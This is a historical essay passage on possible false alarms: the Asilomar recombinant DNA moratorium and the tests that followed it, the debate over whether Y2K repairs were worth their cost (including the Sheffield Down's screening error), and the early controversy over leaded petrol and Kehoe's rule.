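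The technique soon became much easier. In 1972 Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco found a restriction enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends on DNA, so any two pieces cut with it will join. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to combine two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics. This raised a second fear, that a resistance gene added to a harmless strain might end up in one that causes disease, because bacteria pass plasmids to one another. When Boyer described the work at a conference in June 1973, someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards.

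### The pause and the conference

The Academy turned to Berg, who brought a small group together in April 1974. Their meeting led to a letter published that July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). Its eleven signatories, who included Cohen and James Watson, asked scientists everywhere to join them in postponing two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they lacked in nature. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and might be holding up worthwhile research.

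The scientists who called for the pause had no power to enforce it. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that many scientists protested but everyone observed the pause, and calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Compliance was easier because few laboratories could yet do the work, and no company had products or customers that depended on it.

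About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infections, asked members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that could cause epidemics. They admitted that they had too little. Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the pause, now wanted it to end without the detailed restrictions that the panel proposed. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, helped to break the deadlock by promoting the use of bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that a leak would be much less dangerous.

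On the third evening, lawyers explained to the scientists how courts might hold them liable for an accident. Fredrickson thinks this strengthened their resolve to reach their own agreement. The next day they approved a provisional statement, with only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voting against it.

The final version, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, allowed most work to resume if the containment matched the estimated risk. Precautions were to be strictest at the start and change as knowledge improved. The participants still ruled out some experiments for the time being, including cloning toxin genes and DNA from highly dangerous microbes. They also asked for research on what they did not know, such as how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory.

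### Containment rules and the Cambridge dispute

An advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules. NIH issued full guidelines in mid-1976. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, each of which added precautions to the one below:

| Level | Main precautions |
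|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary practice in a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air flows into the whole laboratory, so that microbes do not drift out |
| P4 | All work in airtight cabinets, which scientists reach into through gloves |

A separate scale, EK1 to EK3, covered biological containment. At EK1, scientists used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories since the 1920s. For the higher levels they had to weaken it further, for example by making it dependent on nutrients scarce outside the laboratory, or sensitive to sunlight and to the bile acids in the gut. They also had to give NIH data on how well the weakened bacteria survived. The guidelines paired each type of experiment with a physical and a biological level, and prohibited some experiments.

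Despite the rules, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called in 1976 for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a review board whose members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few additional restrictions, and the council agreed. Citizens with no career at stake had reached nearly the same view as the scientists. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The guidelines therefore bound only institutions that took federal money, and companies followed them voluntarily.

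### Testing the danger

The case for looser rules began with K-12 itself. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that the strain was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. K-12 had adapted to life in the laboratory and lacked several abilities that a gut pathogen needs, such as attaching to the intestine. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama had reached a similar conclusion that spring. His change of mind is better evidence than the opinion of someone who had never been worried. In 1974 he had sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions than Berg's group wanted, and he later built the best-known weakened strain.

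NIH also paid for a direct test of the fear that engineered bacteria could spread cancer. Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin worked with polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and causes tumours in some rodents. They inserted its complete genome into plasmids and put these into a weakened strain of K-12. This combination gave a gut bacterium a good chance to pass on a working tumour virus, if it could do so at all. They did the work under P4 conditions at Fort Detrick in Maryland. A local man sued on behalf of his young son to stop the experiment, but a judge let it proceed in February 1978.

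The group fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, then checked the animals' blood for polyoma antibodies, a sign of infection, and found none. They also tested purified recombinant DNA and bacterial viruses that carried polyoma DNA. Some injected mice became infected when the material held two copies of the polyoma genome joined end to end, from which a cell can recover one intact copy. Even then, infection was far less likely than with polyoma itself. The group concluded in *Science* in 1979 that growing the viral DNA in *E. coli* K-12 had reduced its activity by many orders of magnitude.

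In a companion study that helps to explain the result, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) compared whole polyoma virus with its naked DNA, stripped of the protein coat. When injected, the naked DNA was about 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at establishing an infection. Injecting between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram of the DNA was enough to infect the average mouse, but mice that ate micrograms of it, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected. Both barriers would have protected anyone who swallowed escaped bacteria, since the viral DNA had no coat and would have had to get through the gut.

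According to Talbot, by 1983 scientists in thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated harm. That record is good evidence against an epidemic of gut disease, which doctors would have noticed, but much weaker evidence against cancer, which can take decades to appear. The mouse experiments are better evidence on the cancer risk.

### How the rules loosened

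NIH issued the first major revision of its guidelines in December 1978. It lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted those with the least potential for harm. Under a new procedure, anyone could propose further changes, the public could comment, and the committee would vote in an open meeting. NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months. By 1982 it had exempted many more experiments and reduced the need for prior approval. That October, US regulators approved human insulin made by *E. coli*, the first drug produced with recombinant DNA.

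The polyoma group published its results after the 1978 revision, so the results confirmed the first loosening and helped to justify later ones. The revision itself rested mainly on the agreement at Falmouth and on a similar meeting about viruses at Ascot in England. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, it also suggested shifting the burden of proof to people who wanted special precautions. This reversed the reasoning of the ethicist Daniel Callahan, whose comments on the original guidelines are recorded in the *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. He had argued that scientists had a duty to do no harm but no duty to do this research, so an uncertain hazard called for caution.

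Many working scientists thought the rules should have been relaxed sooner. Kevin Struhl of Harvard Medical School, who did such experiments at the time, recalled in a 2001 review of Fredrickson's memoir, *The Recombinant DNA Controversy*, that nearly everyone doing the work considered the hazards negligible and followed the rules grudgingly. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the NIH committee, wrote in the memoir's foreword that the caution set research back by two or three years at most. He thought the initial strictness was reasonable given what people knew, and that the larger mistake was to issue the 1976 guidelines without a clear way to revise them. The strict rules for ordinary work with K-12 now seem to have been a response to a false alarm, and to have done relatively little harm.

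### Objections to the process

The most common complaint was that the scientists had regulated themselves. Berg chose the people invited to Asilomar, nearly all of them molecular biologists, and reporters could attend only if they published nothing until the end. During the conference, Science for the People circulated an open letter calling for public participation and a longer pause. The signatories, also geneticists and molecular biologists, doubted that their colleagues could regulate the work wisely on their own. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

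NIH later met part of this objection. Its committee began with 14 members, all scientists, and by the end of 1978 it had 25, at least six of whom had to come from fields such as law, public health or the environment. Each university's safety committee had to include two outsiders. NIH could also punish people who broke the rules. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA to treat two patients abroad without permission, and he lost NIH funding as a result. But NIH still both wrote the rules and paid for the research, and Walters saw good arguments for separating the two roles in future.

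Critics also questioned the choice of experiments. The environmental magazine Grist retells the historian Susan Wright's account of a meeting at which scientists discussed how to test the risks. One said that using known pathogens would make more scientific sense but be politically unwise. Another called it "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Grist also reports that weakened bacteria gave some animals tumours and that these results never appeared in a major journal. The polyoma group published its hamster and mouse tests in *Science*, so the charge of concealment looks weak. The complaint about avoiding pathogens is stronger, because tests on a weak strain cannot show that the same genes would be harmless in a robust one. The biologists Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* in December 1979 that the experiments had not covered all the risks. NIH partly allowed for this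 limit by relaxing the rules for K-12 much further than those for dangerous microbes.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* reports that a 1981 congressional technology assessment found the early fears of accidentally creating and releasing dangerous microbes largely unfounded, but did not consider the techniques "totally without risk".

The most serious omission was deliberate misuse. The organizers kept biological weapons off the agenda, and the *Summary Statement* deals only with accidents. The Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar, and at about the same time its government was starting a secret programme to use genetic engineering in weapons. One aim was to make plague and anthrax resistant to antibiotics, which closely resembles the first kind of experiment Berg's group had asked everyone to postpone. None of the evidence about K-12 concerned this danger,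 so people who became calmer about recombinant DNA in general were calmer than the evidence justified.

### Why the calm was justified

People were right to be calm about accidents with E. coli K-12, partly because biologists had paused when only a few laboratories were doing the work. A mistake at that stage would have been small, and stopping disrupted little research. A pause in 1985 would have been far harder to arrange, because thousands of laboratories and a new drug industry were involved by then.

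It also helped that researchers could test the danger. In a sealed room, they could find out within months whether bacteria carrying tumour-virus DNA would infect animals, and a positive result would have been hard to miss. The people who set the rules then used the results. Asilomar's participants had said in advance that precautions should change with the evidence, and from 1978 NIH had a public procedure for changing them. If the mice fed the bacteria had fallen ill, NIH could have used the same procedure to tighten the rules.

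### The 2025 anniversary and mirror bacteria

In February 2025, about 300 people met at Asilomar for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. They included ethicists, security specialists and social scientists as well as biologists, and this time biological weapons were on the agenda. Groups of participants wrote separate appeals that others could sign, rather than trying to agree on one set of rules. Many participants signed an appeal opposing the creation of mirror life.

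Two months earlier, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists had warned about this possibility in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), in *Science*. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life uses mostly one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize and break down microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop it, as might the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The group feared lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Nobody can build such an organism yet, and the group thought it would take at least a decade. Adamala had worked towards a mirror cell herself before she gave up the project.

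The warning has since gained support. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on making mirror cells. Scientists who met in Manchester that September debated where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules could serve as long-lasting drugs, and few people want to ban them. A mirror version of the ribosome, which builds proteins, is a harder case because it would help chemists produce such drugs but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell.

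As in 1974, scientists have raised the alarm before the technology exists in usable form, but they cannot check the danger of mirror bacteria in the same way. They can test how immune cells respond to mirror-image molecules, but they would have to make a whole mirror bacterium to find out whether it would infect an animal. The Caltech biologist Robert Sinsheimer had a similar worry about recombinant DNA when NIH was drafting its first guidelines. He said people could stop producing the pesticide DDT but could not recall an organism that had escaped and was reproducing. This did not matter for E. coli K-12, which turned out to be too feeble, but it might matter for a mirror bacterium.

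## The year 2000 computer problem

Organizations spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs for the year 2000 computer problem (Y2K, or the Millennium Bug), and 1 January 2000 passed with little trouble. Experiments helped to settle the argument over recombinant DNA, but people still disagree about whether the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster or no disaster was coming.

### The fault

From the 1950s, programmers commonly stored a year as two digits, so 1970 became 70. Computer memory was expensive, and programmers recall in an oral history from Columbia Engineering that many early databases copied the layout of punched cards, which had little room. Programmers expected later programs to replace theirs long before 2000.

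Bowen (2015) gives the example of a program that calculates the age of someone born in 1970. In 1995 it subtracts 70 from 95 and gets 25. In 2000 it subtracts 70 from 0, and either stops with an error or returns an age of minus 70.

The same mistake could cost money. Suppose a bank lent $1,000 at 5 percent simple interest at the start of 1998. By the start of 2000, the borrower owes two years' interest, or $100. A program that subtracts 98 from 0 gets minus 98 years and calculates that the bank owes the borrower $4,900. If the program ignores the minus sign, it bills the borrower $4,900.

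Programmers could fix two-digit years by storing all four digits. They could also keep two digits and have the program read, say, 00 to 29 as the 2000s and 30 to 99 as the 1900s, which was quicker but only postponed the problem to 2030. Either way, they first had to find the dates, which The New York Review of Books described as buried in obscure ways in many kinds of programs. It also estimated that there were about 50 billion microchips inside medical devices, factory controls and other equipment, and nobody knew how many of them depended on the date.

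### Predictions and costs

In *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), the software engineer Martyn Thomas recalls fears of power cuts, dry taps, vanished bank records and aircraft failing in flight. Forrester predicted serious failures in essential systems at 300 of the world's largest corporations, according to Archives of IT. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired a special US Senate committee on the problem, said in June 1998 that it might be a bump in the road or might set off a major worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), his committee said that consumers who lost faith in their banks could throw the economy into turmoil even if the computers kept working.

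Nobody agreed on how to count the cost of the repairs. Many organizations simply allowed a dollar for each line of code. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), gives these estimates:

| Spending by | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $8.34 billion | Office of Management and Budget |
| United States | About $100 billion | Commerce Department |
| United States | $134 billion | IDC |
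| United States | $150–225 billion | Gartner, a consultancy |
| World | $320 billion | IDC |
| World | $500 billion | A *Newsweek* journalist |

The Guardian Weekly has since put the worldwide cost above $560 billion, while admitting that no precise figures exist. IDC's two estimates are the most useful for comparing countries because they come from the same project. The United States had about a quarter of the world's computers but accounted for 42 percent of IDC's total, so Americans spent roughly twice as much per computer as the rest of the world.

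### What failed

Hundreds of systems failed on or after 1 January 2000, mostly in small ways. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down, and $50 million in payments from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, arrived a day late. Some shops charged credit card customers twice because they had not installed a free software update. A boiler pump failed in the Russian Far East and left 8,900 people without heat. The Senate committee took these cases from sources it considered reliable, but it could not verify each one or be sure that the date change had caused it.

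The US military's worst failure involved spy satellites. A ground station that processed their data broke down at 7 p.m. in Washington on 31 December, which was midnight in Greenwich Mean Time, the standard for many military systems. Myers (2000) reported in *In One of Few Problems, Link to Spy Satellite Fails* that the station lost contact with one satellite for two to three hours. Murray (2000) put the whole outage at three days in *Defense*. According to CBS News' *Blind Eyes In The Sky*, the deputy defense secretary, John Hamre, said the outage had "insignificant consequences" and defended the $3.6 billion that the Pentagon had spent on repairs. But one of those repairs had apparently caused the breakdown. According to a news report on the Federation of American Scientists' website (FAS, 2000), experts had tested each part of the new software but never the whole system, because that would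 have meant shutting down a critical computer.

Probably the most serious harm came from a program that got mothers' ages wrong for nearly five months from January 2000. The Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England, used the program, which its own staff had written, to estimate the chance that a fetus had Down's syndrome from the mother's age and blood tests. Doctors offered women whose estimated risk was high amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus that is far more conclusive but can cause a miscarriage.

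Chozos, in *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*, reconstructs the events from the official inquiry. In mid-January a senior nurse at another hospital telephoned the laboratory because too few high-risk results were coming back. She then reported that the program had rated an older woman as low risk, although every woman over 35 belonged in the high-risk group. A member of the laboratory staff asked the colleague who had tested the software for Y2K and was told that the tests had gone properly. A midwife at a third hospital later raised the same concern. The staff realized only in May that something was wrong, when they corrected a mother's date of birth and her risk did not change. When the programmer looked for the fault, he found and fixed it in 37 minutes.

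By then the laboratory had told 158 women with high-risk pregnancies that their risk was low. Chozos reports that two of them gave birth to children with Down's syndrome and two had late abortions. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports four such births and two late abortions. According to the newspaper, the inquiry found that years of success had made the staff overconfident, so they treated the warning signs as tolerable errors.

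### The case that repairs prevented a disaster

Many people who worked on the repairs believe that their work prevented much worse failures. Thomas (2018), who worked on the Y2K programme for British air traffic control, credits "heroics" by some of those involved. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, said in January 2000 that the world as we know it would have ended if everyone had stopped work two years earlier.

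The faults people found beforehand are better evidence than these opinions. In surveys before the date change, more than 70 percent of companies said they had already had Y2K failures, and the public had heard about almost none of them. A software engineer who worked on laboratory systems in the late 1990s recalls finding faults that would have affected a company testing samples from millions of patients in Queensland. The Sheffield case shows what one such fault could do when nobody fixed it in time. If these cases are typical, Y2K is an example of the preparedness paradox, in which a danger looks imaginary because the repairs worked.

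January 2000 would also have been quiet if the danger had been small all along. The Australian economist John Quiggin, the best-known academic critic of the repair programme, points out that people who recommended full repairs took little personal risk, since they could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. Anyone who recommended waiting would save the organization some money at best, and might face blame or a lawsuit if a system failed. The repairers' satisfaction with their own work therefore proves little. Results from places where people did not make the repairs are better evidence.

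### Countries and firms that did little

Quiggin (2005) argues in *The Y2K scare* that countries that did little to prepare had hardly any more trouble than anyone else. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. Most of Eastern Europe and the poorer countries did almost nothing. A British business group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, and the American and Australian governments made plans to withdraw embassy staff from some countries. None of these places suffered a serious breakdown, and neither did the many schools and small firms that had not prepared.

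Quiggin also thinks the evidence was clear by the middle of 1999, because many organizations had already begun a financial year that ended in 2000. In an earlier version of the article, Quiggin (2004) cites Gartner's forecast that 35 percent of failures would occur during 1999. That implied about twice as many afterwards, and since no critical system had failed so far, he argued that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. This argument is less convincing than his comparison of countries, because many large organizations had already repaired their systems, and their lack of failures was not evidence about unrepaired ones.

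One reply from defenders of the repairs is that the unprepared countries did more than Quiggin allows. When the United Nations held its first Y2K meeting in December 1998, about 120 countries sent delegates, and Koskinen guessed that half of them weren't sure why they were there. By June 1999, more than 170 countries sent delegates, and nearly all had begun a serious national effort. The Senate committee thought that outsiders had also underestimated how much repair work people did in the last two months of 1999. By IDC's figures, the world outside the United States spent $186 billion.

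Latecomers also benefited from other people's work. Multinational companies repaired their foreign offices' systems and pressed local suppliers to do the same, and software makers sent out updates to correct their products. Several American failures on the Senate committee's list happened at small firms that had not installed the updates, so an update was probably all that many small firms needed. Quiggin replies that if relying on others worked so well, Australia should have done it too. This is a good argument against what Australia spent, but it does not show that everyone could have waited, since somebody had to write the updates.

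A weaker reply is that the unprepared countries depended less on computers. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that the fault should have done the most damage in countries with old mainframes, not those with the newest equipment.

The last reply is that people fixed systems after they failed. Some countries turned their computers' clocks back, put extra staff on duty or switched to working by hand. Anyone who makes this reply largely concedes Quiggin's case, because "fix on failure" is the cheaper policy he recommended for most systems. That policy works when someone notices the failure quickly and can undo the harm. But in Sheffield the program kept producing believable results, and by the time anyone corrected them, some of the women were in the last weeks of pregnancy.

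Countries may also have hidden some of their failures. According to the Senate committee, 32 countries reported no incidents to the international Y2K centre even though reliable news services had described some there. The incidents the committee lists include a court system in Bari, Italy, that erased its data for 1999, and malfunctions at more than 15 percent of small businesses in France. Surveys in Britain, which had prepared much more, found computer failures at about 5 percent of private firms. The French and British figures may not measure the same thing, but they fit the idea that repairs prevented many small failures. No country could have hidden a national blackout or a banking collapse, so Quiggin is right that countries with modest programmes escaped disaster.

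### Which spending was worthwhile

Even Quiggin favours a "vigorous remediation effort" for critical systems that must run without interruption, such as aircraft navigation. Both sides therefore support fixing air traffic control and similar systems in advance, where a failure could kill people before anyone repaired it.

Quiggin and programmers disagree about large payroll, tax and benefit systems. Quiggin says that these systems miscalculate all the time and that staff usually correct the errors afterwards. Programmers answer that a date fault could hit millions of accounts at once and take days to trace. The programmers have the better case where people depend on each payment, as with pensions and welfare, but both sides are guessing how long the corrections would have taken.

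Neither view justifies much of the effort that went into chips and office equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 percent of the world's 50 billion embedded chips to fail, or at least a billion. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001 percent, or about 500,000 chips. People needed some tests to learn this, but they could have tested samples much earlier. Quiggin, who sat on the board of a government body that mainly published reports, recalls advice to check even its microwave ovens.

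Some of the money would have been well spent even without a date problem, because many organizations used it to replace old computers or to list their systems for the first time. Before Y2K, the Pentagon did not know how many critical systems it had.

Comparing countries cannot tell us what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything. By the time Italy entered 2000, American banks, multinational companies and software makers had already made their repairs. Italy's experience suggests that a country gained little by spending heavily when others had done so, but not that the worldwide effort achieved little. Quiggin also found that neither the Australian nor the American government had seriously compared costs with benefits, so nobody can say what share of the money was wasted. The most reasonable conclusion is that Y2K was an absorbed risk in critical and large shared systems, and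 that the predicted collapse through embedded chips was a false alarm.

### How people remember it

Public opinion soon favoured the sceptics. In a survey of 1,750 computing professionals and consumers in 2000, 63 percent called Y2K mostly hype. Quiggin looked at 160 news stories from October 2003 that mentioned it, and most referred either to an unfounded scare or to the boom and slump in equipment sales. Bowen wrote his 2015 post because a newspaper columnist had implied that Y2K was a hoax. In *Y2K*, Quiggin looks back after 25 years and thinks hardly anyone has changed their mind. Programmers in large organizations remember Y2K as a success, but most other people remember it as one more false alarm.

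In 2026 commentators began to use Y2K as a precedent for AI. In *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids* (2026), the political commentator Egberto Willies accepts that the fault was real but argues that businesses exaggerated it to make money, and that companies are now doing the same with fears about AI. He mainly attacks predictions of mass unemployment and talk of AI as an unstoppable force, and he still wants governments to regulate the companies and protect workers. George Pitcher also used Y2K to argue against alarm about AI in his September column, but he credited the repairs.

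The two men give incompatible accounts of the same event but draw similar comfort from it. Even if Willies is right that much of the fear was commercial, people still had to find out which systems were in danger and fix them. They also had advantages they cannot count on with other technologies, because they knew what the fault was and when it would occur, and could set a test computer's clock forward to see what happened.

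## Leaded petrol

The harm from leaded petrol had no known date, unlike the year 2000 computer fault. Experts warned in the 1920s that lead from car exhausts would slowly poison the public, and several American cities and states banned the fuel after a series of deaths in the factories that made the additive. Then a short government study found no sign of harm, and the fuel went back on sale in 1926. People burned it for another half-century before anyone had good measurements of its effects on children.

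### What the lead did in an engine

A petrol engine draws fuel and air into a cylinder, compresses the mixture with a piston and lights it with a spark. Higher compression gets more work from each litre of petrol. But under high compression, the petrol of the early 1920s could burn sixty or seventy times faster than normal, with a loud knock that alarmed drivers and could damage the engine.

Charles Kettering of General Motors described the search for a cure for engine knock in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) on leaded petrol. His researchers first found that iodine worked, but nobody could obtain enough of it. They tried other compounds, went through the elements systematically and found that heavy ones tended to work best. Tetraethyl lead, a liquid that dissolves in petrol, worked at about one part in 1,300, which made it forty or fifty times as effective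 as anything else they had tried. At first it left lead oxide on the spark plugs, so they added a bromine compound, which kept the engine clean by turning the lead into a form that left through the exhaust and went into the street.

Leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923, when General Motors was trying to overtake Ford with more powerful cars and many people expected American oil to run short. General Motors and its partners called the company that sold the additive "Ethyl", a name that avoided the word "lead". Alcohol was an alternative. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, the company chemist who discovered the additive, had driven a high-compression car to an engineers' meeting on a blend with 30 percent alcohol. He praised alcohol as a fuel but thought that making it from farm waste would cost $2 a gallon. By 1925 he and his boss, Charles Kettering, were telling the public that only lead would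 work. This account comes from Needleman and Gee's chapter *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* in the European Environment Agency's report *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The report also covers some 80 possible false alarms.

Doctors had known since Roman times that lead damages the mind. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service that lead dust would linger over busy streets. Rosner and Markowitz report in *A 'Gift of God'?* that a director at the Service opposed a study because it might take a year, and because ordinary use of the fuel would show whether it was dangerous. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the chairman of DuPont, which was to make the lead additive, about the risk to the public. Midgley replied that nobody had any experimental data, but that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead.

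### The deaths of 1924

Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five men died at a Standard Oil laboratory in Elizabeth, New Jersey, where 49 people worked on tetraethyl lead. Another 35 had tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. The concentrated compound passes through the skin and lungs and can derange someone within days. Workers called DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, "the House of the Butterflies" because poisoned men there snatched at insects that weren't there. The *New York Times* found more than 300 cases of poisoning at Deepwater. Counts of the dead at all the plants ranged from 11 to 15.

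The companies blamed careless workers. Midgley washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters and said he was taking no chance, although he had taken a long holiday in Florida the year before to recover from lead poisoning.

The day after the fifth death in Elizabeth, the US Bureau of Mines published animal experiments that found no danger to the public from exhaust. General Motors had paid for the work, and the contract gave Ethyl the right to approve anything the Bureau published. Scientists at Harvard called the report inadequate, and other critics objected that the Bureau had tested too few animals for too short a time. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned the fuel, and Ethyl suspended sales on 5 May 1925.

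### The conference of May 1925

Cumming brought industry, labour and public health experts together in Washington on 20 May. He told them that no federal law let him restrict the product even if it proved harmful.

Kettering defended the additive on economic grounds, saying that Americans would burn 12 billion gallons of petrol that year and 15 billion the next, and that engines built for better fuel could be at least 50 percent more efficient. Frank Howard, who also represented Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God". He asked whether the country should give up a sure means of saving petroleum because some animals had died in some experiments.

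Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, used his measurements of carbon monoxide in New York's streets to estimate how much lead people would breathe. He calculated that an engine running on leaded petrol would emit about 1.4 milligrams of lead with each litre of carbon monoxide, if none of the lead stuck in the exhaust pipe. Carbon monoxide made up about one part in 10,000 of the air on a busy street, so someone who breathed 4,000 to 5,000 litres of that air over ten hours would inhale roughly half a milligram of lead. Henderson cited an estimate that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning, and he thought garage workers might inhale two and a half.

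Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, doubted that any rules could make the fuel safe. A factory could control its own conditions, she said, "but how are you going to control the whole country?"

Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, replied that 27 months of public use should have brought some poisonings to light. He did not mention that he was a paid consultant to Ethyl. A week earlier he had privately agreed with a colleague who thought lead did not belong in the human body, but he feared that progress could not continue under such restrictions. His public argument treated the absence of reported poisonings over a short period as evidence of safety, which would have been valid only for a poison that acted quickly and that doctors were looking for.

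In a speech on 21 April, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would "come on so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

### The study of 252 men

Most of the public health officials wanted proof of harm before they would support a ban. The conference asked Cumming to appoint seven experts, who had about seven months to report. They had no time to expose people to the fuel and wait, so doctors from the Public Health Service examined men in Ohio who had already been using it:

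| Number of men | Work | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | Drivers | Ordinary petrol |
| 77 | Drivers | Leaded petrol |
| 21 | Garage workers and fuel handlers | Ordinary petrol |
| 57 | Garage workers and fuel handlers | Leaded petrol |
| 61 | Factory workers | Heavy lead dust |

The seven experts reported the results in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, U.S. Public Health Service, 1926). The study was careful for its time. Only the doctor who took each man's work history knew which group the man was in. The other examiners tested the men's strength, measured the lead in their stools and looked for stippled red blood cells, a sign that the body has absorbed lead. They found no decisive sign of lead poisoning in the men who used leaded petrol, and the two groups of drivers excreted practically the same amount of lead. The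 factory workers did have clear symptoms, so the methods could detect ordinary lead poisoning.

But the men had typically used the fuel for only about two years, and the study included no women or children. The sample was also small. Under the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, the failure rate after n trials without a failure could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. With 134 exposed men and no clear case of poisoning, the true rate could have been about 2 percent. At that rate, hundreds of thousands of people would have been poisoned if all the country's drivers had switched to leaded petrol.

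The committee found "at present no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline", provided regulations controlled it. Its members admitted they had studied few people for a short time. They warned that even the slight storage of lead they had seen might eventually cause "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". They said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged Cumming to ask Congress for money to continue it.

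The government never did this research. Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati toxicologist who worked for Ethyl, wrote in 1928 that the industry should pay for further studies, under the Public Health Service's supervision. For the next four decades, Ethyl and General Motors funded nearly all research on tetraethyl lead.

The public mood changed much faster. In September 1926 the communist *Daily Worker* mocked the return of leaded petrol. Sparks (1926), in *Ethyl Gas*, imitated a relieved motorist who reasons that "they had an investigation and now everything is sitting pretty". The motorist admits that people who make or mix the stuff may still be in danger, but decides that they don't matter. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission called leaded petrol "entirely safe" for the public and ordered a competitor to stop criticizing it. By then at least 70 percent of American petrol contained lead.

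### Kehoe's rule and natural lead

Kehoe told the 1925 conference that Ethyl would stop selling the fuel at once if anyone showed "an actual hazard", but that nobody should discard such a useful material "on the basis of opinions". Historians call this demand for proof of harm before action "Kehoe's rule". Henderson wanted substances like tetraethyl lead kept off the market until someone had proved them harmless.

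Kehoe's rule has some merit, since nobody can prove that a product will never hurt anyone, and Henderson's standard would have kept many useful things off the market. But the rule works only if someone independent is looking for the harm. General Motors, DuPont and Ethyl had paid to set up the laboratory Kehoe ran, and few other scientists had money to study the question, so a lack of proof was weak evidence of safety.

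Kehoe also argued that some lead in the body was natural. In his early studies he compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with others at the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that its mere presence could not indicate poisoning. Critics objected that dust in the plant had contaminated the comparison group. Kehoe eventually accepted this and went to a remote farming village outside Mexico City, where he found lead in the villagers' excreta, food and utensils. He took this as evidence that everyone absorbs lead from the soil and that such amounts are harmless.

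Neither step was sound. The utensils alone could have contaminated the villagers' food, and plenty of natural things are bad for people. But nobody had measured how much lead people carried before they began to mine it, so Kehoe's claim was hard to refute.

### Patterson's measurements

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came across lead pollution by accident while working out the age of the Earth from tiny amounts of lead in rocks and meteorites. He had to keep stray lead out of his samples, and he found it in the air, on the equipment and in the chemicals. He began to suspect that most of the lead other researchers had measured as "natural" was pollution.

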